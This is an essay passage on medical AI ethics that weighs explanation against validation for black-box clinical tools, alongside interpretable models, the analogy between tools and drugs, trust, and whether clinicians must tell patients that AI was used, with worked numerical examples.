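Supporters of explanation point out that a clinician has to justify her decision to the patient, notice when a tool does not fit that patient, and answer for the result. They argue that if she cannot do these things without knowing why the tool gave its output, she needs an explanation, however well the tool performs on average.

Holm's argument for the first duty relies on shared decision-making, the ideal that clinician and patient weigh the evidence together and choose in light of what the patient values. He takes an example from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which a black box ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. Her doctor can list the side effects and say that the system is accurate, but cannot explain why it ranked this treatment above the alternatives. Holm concludes that validation is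 not enough for decisions of this kind, though it may be enough for others.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that informed consent has never required anyone to explain a mechanism. They cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, yet doctors still treat these patients with their consent. The point about mechanisms is fair, but the woman in the example wants to compare her options, so she needs to know how long women like her lived after each treatment, how often the cancer returned, and how certain the figures are. A validated black box could supply all of that without explaining its calculation. The obstacle is the ranking, because it combines those figures with someone else's view of what matters most.

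The second duty is to notice when the tool is wrong about a patient. Performance figures give a doctor who disagrees with a black box a rational way to decide who is right, though some philosophers believe she has none. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, the tool is right for 90% of patients, the doctor is right for 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The table shows what happens with 1,000 patients.

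| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 720 | 180 |
| **Tool wrong** | 80 | 20 |

The clinician and the tool disagree about 260 patients, and the tool is right about 180 of them, or 69%. If she knows nothing else, she should defer to the tool, and she would then be right about 900 patients. An explanation that helped her recognize the 80 cases in which she is right and the tool is wrong could raise that number to 980.

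A good explanation could help a lot, but the experiments give little reason to think that current ones do. A list of the tool's inputs might provide some of that help. A doctor who knows that the tool has no information about the patient's breathlessness has a specific reason to think that this is one of the 80. The 69% also depends on the tool having received the right data. If it used another woman's prescriptions, its usual accuracy does not apply to this patient.

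The third duty is to answer for errors. Holm calls clinicians epistemically responsible, meaning that they must be able to defend the evidence they rely on, and he thinks it is only fair to give them the means to do so. Durán and Jongsma respond that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners without being able to explain how the scanners work. Blackman and Veerapen reject that comparison because radiologists understand the physics. They prefer to compare black boxes with clinical guidelines, since about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence.

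The comparison with guidelines also has a weakness, because a doctor can read a guideline even if it lacks proof. She can see which patients it covers and often find a rating of the evidence behind it. If she departs from it, she can write down why. If a tool gives her only a score of 82 and no list of inputs, she can record that she disagreed, but she can't explain what she thinks the tool got wrong.

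### The case for interpretable models

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley and colleagues defend models that clinicians can understand directly, and do not think post hoc explanations can resolve the dispute. They accept London's comparison with drugs as an argument against banning black boxes, but it does not follow that doctors should have no preference between a black box and a model they can understand.

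Hatherley and colleagues mainly argue that accuracy helps patients only if clinicians respond well to a tool's output, and that experts are especially likely to reject algorithms they consider opaque, even accurate ones. Suppose 100 patients need a treatment. A black box identifies 90 of them, but doctors act on only 60% of its alerts, so 54 patients are treated. An interpretable model identifies 80, and doctors act on 75% of its alerts, so 60 are treated, six more than with the more accurate model. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy may itself be a lethal prejudice.

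The example depends entirely on how doctors respond, and London could fairly ask his critics to measure that. If doctors acted on 70% of the black box's alerts, 63 patients would get treatment and the black box would be the better choice. Doctors might also act on more of an interpretable model's false alarms. Hatherley and colleagues add that developers should take clinicians' preference into account even if it is a prejudice, because an unused tool doesn't help patients. That is sensible advice for developers, but a hospital might do better to train its staff.

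They also question whether clinicians always want the most accurate tool. In a study by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves. One said that such a tool "doesn't have to be very accurate". This works when the pathologist can examine the slide, but a purchased readmission score does not point a nurse to anything to examine.

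### Whether a tool is like a drug

Supporters of validation rely heavily on the comparison with drugs, which assumes that the product in use is the same as the one that was tested. A lithium tablet made today contains the same compound as the tablets in the trials, and factories check each batch. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. People also decide how an algorithm works, whereas the way aspirin works is a natural fact.

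| | Lithium tablet | Fixed model on the hospital's own data | Fixed formula with a purchased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays the same after the trial | The compound and the dose | The model's weights | The weights on each input, including the score |
| What can change | Patients, other medicines | Patients, laboratory tests, record-keeping | All of these, and the supplier's method and sources |
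| Who was in the trial | The trial report describes them | The hospital can describe them | The hospital may not know whose data shaped the score |
| Who can detect a change | Manufacturer and regulator | The hospital | The supplier, or the hospital if it monitors scores |

Even an unaltered tool may work less reliably in a new setting than a drug would. One paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists in development. At a hospital in Thailand, the model could not grade many photographs because of poor lighting. Clinic lighting does not alter a tablet, although a drug trial's result may also fail to apply to other patients.

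A drug's effectiveness can also change over time. An antibiotic keeps its composition while bacteria become resistant to it, so a trial from 30 years ago may be a poor guide to whether it works now. Doctors still use antibiotics, because laboratories track resistance. The factory example is the same kind of problem, and monitoring is a reasonable response to it.

A change in a purchased score is different because the product itself has changed. In the readmission example, a trial that ended in March tested a combination of formula, supplier's method and nurse that no longer existed in April. The hospital could repeat the test, but that takes time. Suppose it flags 40 patients a month and the supplier revises its method every three months. If 48 of the 120 patients flagged in three months come back within 30 days, the positive predictive value is 40%, and the true figure could plausibly be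 from about 31% to 49%. The last results arrive at the end of the fourth month, when the supplier's next version has already been running for a month, so the hospital would always have proof only about the previous version.

Validation can still justify relying on such a tool, but only alongside evidence that the tool has not changed in a way that matters. A contract that freezes the supplier's version, notice of updates, and a log of incoming scores would each provide some of that evidence. An explanation of the output would not, because the hospital's formula was already readable and an attribution would only have named the purchased score. Data from outside suppliers therefore weakens the case for relying on a past trial, but it does not strengthen the case for post hoc explanations.

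### Trust in a person and reliance on an instrument

Holm points out that people use "trust" for two attitudes. One is reliance, the expectation that something will work, which is all we need when we use a thermometer. The other is trust in the full sense, which includes a belief about motives. A patient who trusts her doctor expects the doctor to be competent and also to care what happens to her. She would feel annoyed if the thermometer failed, but she would be betrayed if the doctor lied to her. An AI system has no motives of the right kind, so Holm thinks it can be reliable but not trustworthy in the full sense.

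The people who make and sell a clinical tool have motives, even if the tool does not. If a supplier doubles its software's scores without notice, the supplier has treated the hospital badly, not the software. Hatherley and colleagues describe a proposal by Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning for "institutional explanations", which cover who designed a system, what they did to avoid bias, and how they worked with clinicians. These explanations give doctors grounds for trusting or distrusting the company. It would also be useful to include the company's record of announcing changes.

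When a doctor passes on an output whose basis cannot be traced, her patient trusts it partly because he trusts her, and how much depends on what she says. If she says, "You are likely to be back in hospital within a month," she is making the prediction herself, and the patient will assume that she has reasons for it. If she instead says, "A program that we have tested here puts your risk at 60%," she is reporting a result and vouching that the hospital tested the program, that the figure belongs to this patient, and that nothing in her own examination contradicts it.

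She says the same kind of thing when she reports a potassium level from a laboratory, though few doctors could explain how the analyzer works. But the laboratory labels the tube, calibrates the machine and can repeat the test. If nobody at the hospital can check which claims went into the purchased score, she cannot honestly vouch that it belongs to this patient. She can tell the patient that too, but the patient may reasonably wonder why she mentioned the score.

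### Telling patients that AI was used

Many ethicists think clinicians must tell patients when they use AI. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects that duty for tools that support a clinician's decision and do not keep learning after release. He answers four arguments for it:

| Argument for telling patients | Hatherley's objection |
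|---|---|
| AI carries risks, such as bias and poor performance at new sites | Hospitals should fix or withdraw unsafe tools, not ask patients to accept them |
| Patients have a right to refuse AI, so they must know about it | The right is too broad, and offering a second pathway without AI would be costly |
| Many patients would decide differently if they knew | Preferences alone cannot decide what doctors owe patients, who may be prejudiced |
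| Hidden values and unexplained outputs undermine shared decisions | Textbooks contain values too, and disclosure does not explain the output |

He also worries that a hospital could use disclosure to protect itself, by claiming that patients who were told about a poor tool had accepted the risk. He argues only that a clinician who doesn't tell patients has not necessarily done wrong, not that telling them is a bad idea.

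*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that US law should require doctors to tell patients when AI has become a meaningful participant in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Doctors would not have to explain how the AI works or offer care without it. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, a US court held that doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant. Courts already apply this idea to who does the work, for example when another surgeon takes over, a trainee takes part, or an outside firm reads a scan.

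The disagreement is largely about what AI resembles. Hatherley, following the law professor Glenn Cohen, compares it with other influences on a doctor's judgment, such as journal articles and half-remembered lectures, which nobody expects her to list. Rodriguez compares it with a substitute surgeon. Each comparison fits some tools. A program that checks a dose is close to a textbook, while one that rules out a tumor before a doctor signs the report has done much of the interpretation. Rodriguez's rule may be hard to apply to tools between these extremes, because a clinician with automation bias may not realize how much the software influenced her.

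Hatherley's reply about prejudice is weaker than his other objections. He argues that a reasonable patient would not avoid AI, since people who avoid algorithms do so even when the algorithm performs better. But avoiding a tool is irrational only if there is good evidence that it performs better. A patient may reasonably be suspicious of a purchased score that has changed since its last test.

Neither relies on the most practical reason for telling patients, which is that they can correct the data. The 70-year-old woman with heart failure paid cash for her tablets at another pharmacy in June, so the insurer has no record of the purchase. She can correct the mistake if the doctor says, "Your record suggests that you stopped taking your heart tablets in June," but not if the doctor says only, "We used AI to estimate your risk." The doctor can be that specific only if the supplier has told the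 hospital what the score was based on.
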